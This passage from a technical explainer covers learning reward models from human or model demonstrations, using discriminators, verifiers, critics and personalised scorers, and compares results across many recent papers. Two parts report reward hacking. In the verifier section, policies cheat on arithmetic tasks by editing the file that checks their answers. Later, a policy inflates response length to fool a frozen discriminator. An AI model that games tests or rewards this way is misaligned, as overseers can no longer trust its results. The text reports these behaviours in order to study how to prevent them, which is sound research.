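An output of 0.8 therefore means a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so Ruth is four times as likely as the model to write that reply. An output of 0.5 means they are equally likely to write it. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit, which most classifiers compute just before converting it to a probability.

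In the earlier example, Ruth writes the terse reply 80% of the time and the reference model 40%. The best discriminator outputs 0.67 for the terse reply and 0.25 for the long one. Their logits differ by $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, the same reward gap as for SFT with $\alpha = 1$. When the drafts come from the reference model, the discriminator and the implicit reward of a perfectly trained SFT policy measure the same ratio. The discriminator has no extra information about Ruth, but it may learn the ratio better from limited data because recognising her replies can be easier than writing them.

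### Why the signal fades

Suppose the developer trains the policy on this reward until it writes the terse reply 75% of the time. A new discriminator, trained on the improved drafts, outputs 0.52 for the terse reply and 0.44 for the long one, and the gap between their logits shrinks from 1.79 to 0.29. Once the policy writes the terse reply 80% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both.

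The discriminator measures how Ruth's replies differ from the current policy's. Once the policy matches her, its training has succeeded, but the discriminator has no difference left to measure and is a poor scorer to keep. It no longer scores terse replies higher than long ones, although Ruth still prefers terse ones. As with SFT, its scores are arbitrary for replies that neither Ruth nor the policy would ever write.

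A developer who wants a scorer they can keep using can save the first discriminator, which is trained to tell Ruth's demonstrations from the original model's responses, or mix old drafts into the later training data.

### Alternating between the scorer and the policy

The standard procedure comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It repeats three steps.

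1. The policy writes responses to the prompts that the demonstrations answer.
2. The developer trains the discriminator to separate the demonstrations from these responses.
3. The developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning to raise its score, usually with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model.

There are several ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, a workshop version of *Inverse-RLignment*, derive one from the KL divergence in the opposite direction to SFT's:

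$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\mu(y \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute the divergence directly, because Ruth's probabilities are unknown. But the logit of a perfect discriminator equals $\log\mu - \log\pi$, so training the policy to increase the average logit reduces the divergence.

Other methods use $\log D$ or $D$ itself instead of the logit. All three rank drafts in the same order, so the choice affects training but not best-of-N selection. If the output for a bad draft falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the logit and $\log D$ both fall by 2.3, while $D$ falls by only 0.009. The logit and $\log D$ can therefore produce very large penalties, and $D$ barely distinguishes between bad drafts.

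### Recognising the writer instead of the quality

A classifier learns whatever separates its two classes most easily. If Ruth types two hyphens where the model prints a dash, the classifier can tell her demonstrations from the model's responses almost perfectly without learning anything about which replies she prefers. It will then be useless for ranking the model's drafts, because they all contain dashes.

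Sun and van der Schaar expected this to be a serious problem whenever a person or a stronger model writes the demonstrations. They therefore use the demonstrations only to fine-tune the model, then train the discriminator to separate the tuned model's responses from the original model's. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same model, so they have fewer irrelevant differences. Sun and van der Schaar train the discriminator only once, because alternating between training it and training the model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

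With unlimited data, this discriminator would reproduce the SFT policy's implicit reward, because its logit would be the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original model's. The method therefore approximates that reward with a separate classifier and can't correct anything SFT learned wrongly.

They tested it with demonstrations by GPT-4, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The fixed discriminator chose better responses than discriminators that used the demonstrations themselves as positive examples. GPT-4 also compared its choices with those of a reward model trained on human comparisons. The discriminator's choices won 42% of these comparisons and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. Against an ordinary response from the SFT policy, they won 68% on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness.

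The discriminator matched a reward model trained on human comparisons, which is a strong result, but the test favoured the discriminator. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, so a scorer that had learned to recognise GPT-4's habits would do well. The base models were also very small by later standards: GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness.

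### Training the reward in rounds

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues train a reward model and a policy in repeated rounds. In each round, they pair every demonstration with a response from the current policy and train the reward model with the usual ranking loss, always treating the demonstration as the winner. They then train the policy on that reward. The reward that minimises the ranking loss is the same log ratio a discriminator would learn, up to a constant for each prompt. Unlike DITTO, the method uses a reward model separate from the policy.

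The method's derivation differs slightly from its practical algorithm. In the derivation, the reward changes in small steps, rising on demonstrations and falling on the policy's responses. When the two match, the changes cancel and the learned reward stays the same. The practical algorithm instead minimises the ranking loss against each new policy, and minimising it fully would make the reward signal fade again.

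The researchers first tried the method on summaries of online posts, using 10,000 demonstrations from a 6.9-billion-parameter model to train a 1-billion-parameter policy. The policy's win rate against the demonstrator rose from 24% after SFT to 33%. The reward model also predicted human comparisons better with each round. The signal had evidently not faded yet, as expected, since the policy still lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the demonstrator. But the demonstrator had learned from human comparisons, so the method recovered preferences that people had already supplied as comparisons.

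A second experiment used dialogues and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 55.9% before this training to 69.8% after two rounds. Accuracy was only 38.9% for the implicit reward of a policy trained with SPIN, which supports keeping the reward in a separate model. However, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The demonstrations probably gave little guidance on when to refuse, so a scorer trained to prefer them could unintentionally lose a general preference it had before.

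Ruth could also supply some comparisons. AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), a 2024 method by Li and colleagues, trains one reward on both demonstrations and comparisons. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes the method as combining the probability of the demonstrations with the evidence from comparisons, and alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy. This suits Ruth because comparisons can provide information missing from her emails, such as how she ranks two kinds of reply that she never sends.

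### Adding a verifier

Demonstrations may teach a discriminator much more about style than about correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, studied this using 22,000 corrections that programmers had made to faulty Python programs. A policy trained on the discriminator's score alone learned to make small edits, as the programmers did, but its fixes were no more likely to work. When they rewarded the policy only for passing the programs' tests, it fixed more bugs but tended to rewrite the code from scratch.

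Their method, VARL, multiplies the two signals:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the tests}\,] \cdot D(x,y)$$

A fix that passes the tests with a discriminator output $D$ of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, while a fix that fails gets 0, however human it looks. VARL uses $D$ itself as the reward because it is never negative. With a negative reward such as $\log D$, a policy could increase its total reward by failing more tests. VARL raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the programmers'.

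Software can check the date and room in a draft of Ruth's reply against the hall's calendar. A verifier that did this would give a score of zero to any email with the wrong date, however much it sounded like her. It wouldn't help with taste, because there is no record to check it against.

Damani and colleagues also tested their method with a flawed verifier. The policy had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that checked its answers. The demonstrations came from the OpenAI model o4-mini, and a tenth of them also cheated. With SFT followed by training on the verifier's reward, more than 96% of responses exploited the flaw, even with a KL penalty, compared with 1% with VARL. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common in the policy's responses, it became a sign that the policy had written them, so the discriminator began to give cheating responses lower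 scores.

A discriminator can penalise overused habits in the same way. In a test on short stories, training on a language-model judge's verdicts gave more than half the stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of tones much closer to the human one but slightly lowered the judge's win rate.

In the story experiment, a discriminator that received the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. The researchers therefore had another language model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the descriptions.

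### Comparing answers without a verifier

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses the fading signal in tasks that no program can check. The first version of the method used a critic, a language model that reasons about a single answer before labelling it as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy improved, the critic's labels became close to random. Random labels are worse than no signal because the policy keeps receiving rewards and penalties unrelated to its answers.

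In the final method, RARO, the critic sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and may call a tie. The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert and a smaller reward for a tie. The policy earns 1 when the critic picks its answer instead, and some reward for a tie. Suppose a tie earns the critic 0.55. If it is 52% confident in its guess, guessing earns 0.52 on average, so it does better to call a tie. Once the policy matches the expert, it therefore receives the same reward nearly every time, instead of one that depends on the critic's random guesses. This removes the noise from the reward but doesn't restore the training signal, which fades as the policy approaches the expert.

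With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO solved 41.3% of a set of general maths problems. Accuracy fell to 38.6% when the critic could not declare a tie, 36.9% when it judged answers one at a time, and 35.4% when it no longer trained on a store of old answers. On poetry, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human poems with RARO had a win rate of 25.0% against the originals, compared with 5.9% for SFT and 5.1% for repeated rounds of DPO. These results show that a discriminator can help without a verifier, but GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and on following the prompt, so the win rates don't show whether RARO captured any one poet's taste.

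The trained critic was also useful for choosing between answers. When it was used to pick the winners in a knockout tournament between 16 answers to each maths problem, the small model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. Ruth could use a critic like this to choose between drafts, though it would only pick the better of two, without scoring either.

### Eight features and two audiences

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether discriminators could learn different preferences for different groups of users. They took 2,000 prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness and had GPT-5.1 answer each one twice, once for a typical adult and once for a child of about 9 to 13. This gave them 4,000 demonstrations. They also made a smaller set of 500.

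Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers, which the discriminator takes as input. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from Gemma 3 27B, an open language model. Five give the response's mix of topics, which a statistical model infers from its words. The last is the response's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

Each audience has its own logistic discriminator, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs are the eight features, their squares and the products of every pair, so there are 8 + 8 + 28 = 44 weights, few enough for a developer to read them all. However, two responses with the same eight feature values always get the same score, whatever else differs between them. For example, Ruth puts the answer in the first line,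 but this would not affect the score because none of the features records it.

One policy serves both audiences and receives a label for the user's group. It is trained with $\log D$ from that group's discriminator as its reward. After a short warm-up, the discriminators are refit after each batch of responses. In each refit, the original demonstrations and drafts get half of the total weight, and responses from the last 30 steps, together with their matching demonstrations, get the other half.

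### Picking the best of 16 responses

The researchers first fitted the discriminators without training a policy. They used 3,200 demonstrations, along with responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. On new data, a random demonstration scored above a random model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. This percentage is the AUC, and guessing would give 50%.

For each of 400 new prompts per audience, they then took 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the one the discriminator scored highest with another chosen at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where its verdicts disagreed. The discriminator's choice won 54.1% of the time for adults (95% confidence interval 48.8% to 59.3%) and 62.7% for children (57.2% to 67.8%). The adult interval includes 50%, so that result is compatible with no benefit.

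The discriminator was excellent at classifying responses but mediocre at selecting them, as Sun and van der Schaar's warning would lead us to expect. Telling GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B is a different task from ranking 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the audience instructions and one without. The AUC was only 0.68, compared with 0.88 when the sets came from different models, so much of the discriminator's accuracy seems to come from recognising the model rather than what suits the audience. The researchers also point out that the 16 candidates were often similar, which left little to choose between.

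### Training a policy on the learned reward

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model. The table gives each policy's win rate against the original model. "Direct reward" means training the policy to raise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator.

| Demonstrations | Method | Starting point | Adults | Children | Pooled |
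|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | SFT | Original model | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| 4,000 | DPO | Original model | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| 4,000 | Direct reward | Original model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| 4,000 | PARED | Original model | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| 4,000 | DPO | SFT | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| 4,000 | Direct reward | SFT | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| 4,000 | PARED | SFT | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
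| 500 | SFT | Original model | 46.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| 500 | PARED | Original model | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 500 | PARED | SFT | 57.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% |

PARED after SFT has the highest win rate for both audiences. Its pooled win rate is almost 7 points above that of SFT, a clear improvement. Its lead over DPO after SFT is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap and the two policies were never compared directly. DPO also trained on a fixed set of rejected responses, while PARED sampled new ones throughout training. Sampling new responses had helped DITTO considerably, so DPO might have matched PARED if it had done the same.

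DPO without SFT failed, with a win rate of 46.9% that is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The judge's two verdicts differed on 344 of the 800 pairs, which suggests that the training had barely altered the model. Sun and van der Schaar found that DPO on demonstrations worked from an untuned model, so the failure may depend on the training settings. Running SFT first is a simple precaution for developers.

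Without SFT, PARED did no better than the direct reward, which uses no demonstrations and treats adults and children alike. The two methods had almost the same win rates for each audience, so the judge detected no benefit from the demonstrations. After SFT, PARED raised the win rate by 7 points while the direct reward lowered it by 5, so in that setting the discriminators contributed something beyond the two scores.

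That contribution doesn't seem to come from imitating the demonstrations more closely. After SFT, the policy's responses were already so similar to the demonstrations that the AUC for telling them apart was 0.52. PARED then roughly tripled a statistical measure of the distance between the features of the responses and the demonstrations, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the judge's ratings went up. When PARED started from the original model instead, the same measure fell by 69%.

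The refitting scheme may explain part of this. Because half the data's weight stays on the original drafts, the discriminator still favours some responses over others after the policy matches the demonstrations. In the terse-reply example, the gap between the logits would be 0.98 instead of zero when the policy matches Ruth exactly. This keeps the scorer useful, but it also rewards the policy for writing even more tersely than she does, and only the KL penalty limits that.

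### Where the direct reward did better

The method's advantage didn't carry over to a second model. With Gemma 3 4B and the same 4,000 demonstrations, SFT had a win rate of 50.1% against the original model, and PARED after SFT reached 61.8%. The improvement came mainly from the responses for children, while the responses for adults were no better than after SFT. The direct reward reached 75.9% after SFT and 68.4% without it. PARED without SFT reached only 51.7%, and its AUC stayed near 0.8, so the policy's responses never closely resembled the demonstrations.

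With this model, training on the two general scores worked better than training on the learned reward. This may be partly because the judge was told to weigh safety, suitability for the audience, helpfulness and clarity, which are almost the same qualities that the direct reward targets. The direct reward wouldn't have this advantage with a user whose taste differs from general preferences. The two-sentence replies that Ruth prefers, for example, might even get a lower helpfulness score.

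A third experiment used Qwen again, with 4,000 general prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. PARED had a win rate of 71.7% without SFT and 66.6% with it, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone. Starting from SFT helped PARED in the earlier Qwen experiment but hurt it here, so these results don't show whether it helps in general.

### How the policy exploited length

The researchers also trained policies with a discriminator that they fitted at the start and then froze. When training started from the SFT model, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

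This happens because, for adults, the discriminator had positive weights on both length (2.57) and its square (2.75), so these two terms always favour a longer response. Length is measured in units of 2,048 tokens. A response of 574 tokens is 0.28 units long, so the two terms add 0.94 to its logit. At 1,480 tokens, or 0.72 units, they add 3.29. The longer response therefore has about ten times the odds of being a demonstration, not counting the products of length with other features.

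This is a case of reward over-optimisation, in which a policy raises a learned reward so far that the reward no longer tracks what people prefer. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, meaning the policy's responses outscored the demonstrations 92% of the time, but the policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, far below the 79.0% that SFT had already reached.

Refitting corrected the problem by adding the policy's longer responses to the discriminator's training data as examples of policy output, so length no longer distinguished demonstrations from policy responses. The average length ended at 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54 and the win rate was 85.8%. The policy trained with refitting beat the one trained without it 84.2% of the time.

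The exploit was much less of a problem in other conditions. When training started from the original model, the frozen discriminator didn't cause runaway length, and a direct comparison between the frozen and refitted versions had no clear winner. Removing length from the features also made refitting almost unnecessary. After SFT, the win rates were 83.7% with the frozen discriminator and 84.6% with the refitted one. Without SFT, the seven-feature version also reached 84.6%, 12 points above the eight-feature one. Those figures come from a separate round of judging, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of features can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

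Refitting the discriminator doesn't always solve the problem either. Damani and colleagues updated theirs continuously, but the version that received full stories still made the length of the policy's outputs swing back and forth. The safest use of a discriminator is to choose among drafts, because the model would write those drafts anyway.

### From two audiences to one person

GPT-5.1, not humans, wrote the demonstrations in these experiments, despite the paper's title. It followed written instructions, which for the audience of children were to refuse anything even slightly controversial. The discriminators therefore recovered preferences that someone had already put into words, as with the poet and the talk-show host in Cheng and colleagues' dataset. During training, the policy received only the labels "Population: A" and "Population: B" for the audiences. The original model had no information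 about what those letters meant, so part of each win rate probably comes from the policy learning who the users were, which a sentence in the prompt could have supplied.

All the quality results also depend on one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no adult or child read any of the responses. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour certain styles or longer responses, and that their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

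Ruth's 2,000 emails would be enough to fit 44 weights if the features suited her. A developer might record the number of words, which line the answer is on, and whether the email includes a greeting, an apology or parking directions. Named features keep the discriminator from relying on her double hyphens, but they leave out anything the developer didn't think of, such as her turns of phrase.

They don't protect Ruth from her own lapses, such as using the old template that leaves out the parking directions. If she includes the directions in 20% of her replies and the model includes them in 50%, the best discriminator outputs 0.29 for a draft with them and 0.62 for one without. Refitting would only train the policy to leave them out as often as she does. If the developer can read the weights, though, Ruth can look at the weight for parking and say that its sign is wrong.

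## Training one scorer for many people on what each has written

Ruth's six emails are too few to train a discriminator, and most people who want help with their writing haven't kept 2,000. But suppose the company that owns her hall owns fifty more, each with a bookings manager and a folder of sent emails. A developer could train one scorer on all the folders together, even though none of these managers has ever compared two drafts. The scorer would learn how a person's past emails predict their next one. Ruth would need only enough emails to show it how she writes, because the other managers would have supplied the training data.

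Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) built a scorer of this kind in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They first checked whether an ordinary language model already writes drafts that suit the person. If it does, the remaining problem is to pick them out.

### How often a suitable draft is already there

For each prompt, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the task and some of the person's history, and sampled 64 responses. They then chose the response whose wording was closest to what the person wrote. This method, which they call an oracle, cannot be used in practice because it requires already having the person's response, but it sets an upper limit for every other way of choosing.

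The experiments used nine datasets of three kinds. On all nine, the oracle's score was still rising when the pool reached 64 responses. Four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then chose from the same pools, with the person's history in their input. The table gives the best reward model's improvement over a single response, as a share of the oracle's improvement.

| Kind of text | Datasets | Share of the oracle's gain |
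|---|---|---|
| Short texts | News headlines, paper titles, tweets | 4%, 2%, 8% |
| Long answers to questions | Arts, lifestyle, society | −5%, −5%, 0% |
| Explanations of why an item suits a user | Amazon, Yelp, Google | 23%, 6%, 11% |

General reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and on the long answers they did no better than taking the first response. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model can already write responses that suit the person, and that the bottleneck is picking them out. This makes sense if the 64 responses are all fluent and on topic, since general preferences would then barely distinguish between them.

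The percentages probably make the reward models look worse than they are. Ruth might word the same reply differently tomorrow, and among 64 drafts some will share more words with today's version by chance. No scorer could predict the part of the oracle's gain that comes from chance. A reward model that the researchers later trained for this task captured between 22% and 70% of the oracle's gain, which is a more realistic ceiling.

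### Turning one email into 64 labels

To train their own scorer, Ma and colleagues again sample 64 responses to each prompt and label every one by its word overlap with the person's text. The measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers devised for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

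$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

so identical texts score 1 and texts with no word in common score 0.

Suppose Ruth wrote to the quartet, "Your rehearsal has moved to Thursday at six", which is eight words. One draft, also eight words, reads, "Your rehearsal is now on Thursday at six." The longest series it shares with Ruth's message is "your rehearsal Thursday at six", so it scores 10/16 = 0.63. A second draft reads, "I hope you are well. Unfortunately your rehearsal has moved to Thursday at six, and I am sorry for the trouble." It contains all eight of Ruth's words but is 21 words long, so it scores 16/29 = 0.55. The shorter draft gets the higher label, as Ruth would want.

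Some prompts are easier to match than others, so the researchers rescale the labels within each pool by subtracting the pool's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the labels for the 64 drafts average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the two labels become 1.75 and 1.02. The scorer then learns which drafts are better for a given prompt, but its scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

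Unlike DITTO's labels, these rank all 64 drafts against each other. In training, as in use, the scorer scores only drafts by the model, so it can't succeed by recognising Ruth's double hyphens. But the ranking comes from ROUGE-L, not from Ruth, who has seen none of the drafts.

### A small network on the generator's own states

A reward model normally reads each response from the beginning, which is slow for 64 responses. The language model has already processed those texts, and at every token it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next word. Ma and colleagues take the final hidden state of the task, of the person's history and of the response. Each is a list of 3,584 numbers. A network with 2.8 million parameters takes the three lists joined together and returns a score $f$, and training minimises the squared difference from the label $s$:

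$$\big(f(h_{\text{task}}, h_{\text{person}}, h_{\text{response}}) - s\big)^2$$

The scorer has no parameters specific to any one person. It represents a new user by the hidden state of their history (a few retrieved texts or a short summary), so adding Ruth would require no further training. Making the network ten times larger changed the results by at most 0.006 on any dataset. Replacing the squared error with other losses, including the Bradley-Terry ranking loss on pairs of responses, changed them by at most 0.012.

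Scoring 64 responses takes this network a tenth of a millisecond, compared with 2.4 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The tenth of a millisecond assumes the hidden states are already available from writing the responses. The researchers' code recomputes them in a separate pass, which makes their method about 18 times faster than a reward model. Writing the 64 responses takes about 0.65 seconds for short texts and 11 seconds for long ones, so the choice of scorer matters more for short texts.

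### Results on nine datasets

The small network chose better than all four general reward models on every dataset. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.010 ROUGE-L on tweets to 0.048 on Amazon. One more shared word between two 20-word texts adds 0.05, so the largest lead amounts to about one word in twenty.

This comparison favours the network, because it was trained on the quantity that the test measures and the general reward models weren't. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the best of the four, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, on the same kind of labels. The fine-tuned model beat the largest version of the small network on all nine datasets, by 0.004 to 0.026. The small network achieved 45% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's gain. The general reward models evidently failed because of what they were trained to reward, not because a reward model can't do this job.

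Ruth writes a few emails a day, so she could reasonably wait two more seconds for the better scorer. The small network makes more sense for a service with many users. Each figure comes from one training run, and the three sets of long answers had only 77 to 108 test prompts, so small differences between methods mean little.

The network can also guide the model as it writes. When no next word is clearly the most likely, the method shifts the model's probabilities towards words that the network predicts will raise the score. On short texts and long answers, one response written this way usually did about as well as the best of two to four ordinary ones. On tweets it did better than choosing from all 64, but on news headlines it did worse than a single ordinary response.

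More history seems to help a little. For people with fewer than 10 past tweets, the chosen response scored 0.410 on average, and for people with 50 to 99 it scored 0.446. The score on long answers didn't change consistently, and it fell for journalists with 100 or more headlines. These comparisons are between different people, so those who tweet more may just be more predictable. Only three to six past texts go into the prompt, except in the recommendation datasets, which use a summary. Someone with six emails would therefore not be at a great disadvantage.

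To check that the network hadn't just learned the quirks of ROUGE-L, Ma and colleagues scored its choices with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts short runs of adjacent words shared by two texts. The network never trained on BLEU, but its choices scored higher than those of the four general reward models on all nine datasets. Training on ROUGE-L didn't guarantee this, because the two measures rank the same response first in only 12% to 37% of the pools of 64. But BLEU also rewards using the same words as the person, so this test can't show whether shared wording is the right thing to reward.

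### Matching a profile of styles

*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains no scorer and measures similarity of style instead of word overlap. It uses a fixed list of 41 labels, such as formal, concise, vivid and humorous. The method runs a language model over one of the person's texts and, after each token, takes the model's probabilities for the 41 label words as the next word. It rescales these to sum to one and averages them over the text. Ten past texts give a table with ten rows and 41 columns, and the average row is the person's style profile.

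The model then writes ten responses to a new prompt. The method computes a profile for each and returns the response whose profile has the smallest KL divergence from the person's. Suppose there are only three labels, and Ruth's profile is 50% concise, 30% formal and 20% humorous. A response at 40%, 40% and 20% has a divergence of 0.03, and a response at 20%, 50% and 30% has a divergence of 0.19, so the method returns the first.

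Ruth could read such a profile and object to it, which she can't do with a hidden state. But the numbers probably don't measure what their labels suggest. After "Your rehearsal has moved to", the probability that the next word is "concise" is a poor measure of how concise the sentence is, and an email's subject may affect the 41 probabilities as much as its style does. The method also treats the average of Ruth's writing as the target, so it marks down unusually concise drafts as well as unusually long ones.

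The measured gains are very small. On product reviews, Llama2-7B-Chat had a ROUGE-L of 0.1450, compared with 0.1445 without any information about the person. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on examples of the task had 0.1751, compared with 0.1736 for putting retrieved reviews in the prompt. Gains on two other overlap measures were larger, but at most 0.011 over the best alternative. Wu and colleagues report no margins of error, no comparison with choosing at random from the same ten responses, and no human judgements. Their results give little reason to prefer a style profile to a trained scorer.

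### Borrowing from other people's comparisons

All of this avoids asking anyone to compare responses. The rival approach does ask, but it asks each new person very little. It treats a person's reward as a weighted mix of dimensions that everyone shares:

$$r_{\text{person}}(x,y) = w_1\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

Suppose the dimensions are brevity, warmth and formality. A short draft scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 on them, and a long one scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. If Ruth's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, her reward is 0.73 for the short draft and 0.36 for the long one. If Tomas's weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, his reward is 0.40 for the short draft and 0.66 for the long one.

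The model learns the dimensions from many people's comparisons, usually without naming them. For a new person, it has to find only the $K$ weights, and $K$ is often about 10, so a few comparisons can be enough. This is why Shenfeld and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 questions. In the DITTO experiment, the model had to learn everything from one person's choices, and 500 comparisons weren't enough. But a mix can express only tastes that the shared dimensions cover. They probably cover Ruth's preference for short emails but not her own turns of phrase.

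With very few comparisons, the weights are uncertain, so Lee and colleagues represent each person as a bell curve instead of a single point. Each comparison gives an estimate with its own uncertainty. The method combines these estimates, counting the more certain ones more heavily, and the curve narrows as comparisons accumulate. If a person's choices conflict, the curve stays wide and the model makes less confident predictions for them. On the PRISM conversations, the method reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 8.4 points to 2.7. With one comparison per new person, it led the next best method by 1.9 points, a larger lead than with three to nine comparisons.

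*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a large pool of responses that nobody has judged. It predicts whether each person would like each response, then trains on the confident predictions as if they were real judgements. These predictions require scores that are comparable across prompts, but comparisons only determine the difference between scores for the same prompt. In the paper's example, a scorer gives the two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and the two responses to another 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the worse response to the first prompt scores far higher than the better response to the second. *PerSPL* therefore adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each pair towards zero.

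The table gives the accuracy of both methods on people who were not in the training data. "Pooled" is a single Bradley-Terry model for everybody.

| Source | People and task | Comparisons per new person | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated, chatbot answers | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Real, summaries | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | Real, PRISM conversations | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
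| Xu and colleagues | Simulated, chatbot answers | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated from human ratings | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Real, summaries | 50 | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Real, Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

Personalising helps in every row, by 1.4 to 5.1 points for real people and 4.6 to 8.0 points for simulated ones. Simulated users suit the method unusually well. In the chatbot data, for instance, each user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the form a factorised model assumes. The Chatbot Arena result is also based on only 19 new people.

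The unjudged responses contributed little to these figures. When Xu and colleagues trained on the comparisons alone, accuracy for new people fell by only 0.1 to 0.7 points in the four settings they tested. Without the penalty on average scores, the unjudged responses lowered accuracy substantially in one setting, from 69.6% to 62.5% on summaries.

### Using a person's past choices directly

Two other recent methods keep a person's past choices and use them whenever they score a response. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a description of the person and a list of criteria from those choices, then score responses by the criteria. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method predicted 72.7% of choices on a selection of Chatbot Arena data and 65.3% on PRISM, while a pooled reward model predicted 67.2% and 63.3%.

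They also group users by their inferred preferences, and average the person's scores with scores written for similar people. Combining 16 sets of scores for the person with eight for similar people raised accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1% on the two datasets. But 32 sets for the person alone gave 75.6% and 67.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Scores for similar people alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%, below the pooled model on both datasets. Other people's tastes are therefore a poor substitute for the person's own choices, although using them may save some computation.

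A separate experiment, in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, raises doubts about putting a person's past choices in a reward model's prompt. It swapped the labels on each person's past comparisons, so that every chosen response became the rejected one. Models that read the comparisons in their prompt left about 86% of their previously correct predictions unchanged. They were using the history, since it had greatly improved their accuracy in training, but apparently not to work out what the person preferred.

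The researchers' alternative uses each comparison to make a small change to the reward model's weights that raises scores for responses like the chosen one and lowers scores for those like the rejected one. With this method, swapping the labels changed about 78% of the correct predictions. Accuracy with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5% on three sets of simulated users, compared with 49.9%, 58.5% and 50.0% for a pooled model. The last of these sets comes from the same source as the simulated chatbot users in the table above, where both methods exceeded 95%. Accuracy depends so much on how researchers build the users and pairs that only differences within one experiment are worth comparing.

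### A direct comparison of the two approaches

Ma and colleagues compared their network with six personalised reward models on the recommendation data, the only part of their data in which the same people appear repeatedly. Each reward model received comparisons or labelled examples from up to eight of a person's past interactions, while the network received only the summary of the person. All the methods chose from the same 64 responses.

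The network performed within noise of VPL, which the researchers call the strongest factorised model. The network's ROUGE-L scores were 0.264 on Amazon, 0.191 on Yelp and 0.169 on Google, compared with 0.263, 0.192 and 0.170 for VPL. Strictly speaking, VPL summarises a person as a hidden vector, not as a set of weights. Two methods that do use weighted mixes, LoRe and Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF, scored lower than the network on all three datasets. GPO, a model that reads the person's labelled examples before it scores, had the highest scores, at 0.269, 0.196 and 0.174.

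The researchers built the comparisons in this experiment from pools of responses, treating the response with the higher ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, as the person's choice. Nobody actually chose between the responses. The rival methods were therefore learning word overlap too, from far fewer examples per person than real judgements might require, and the test scored them on word overlap. The result looks good for learning without comparisons, but it can't show which approach better predicts what people choose.

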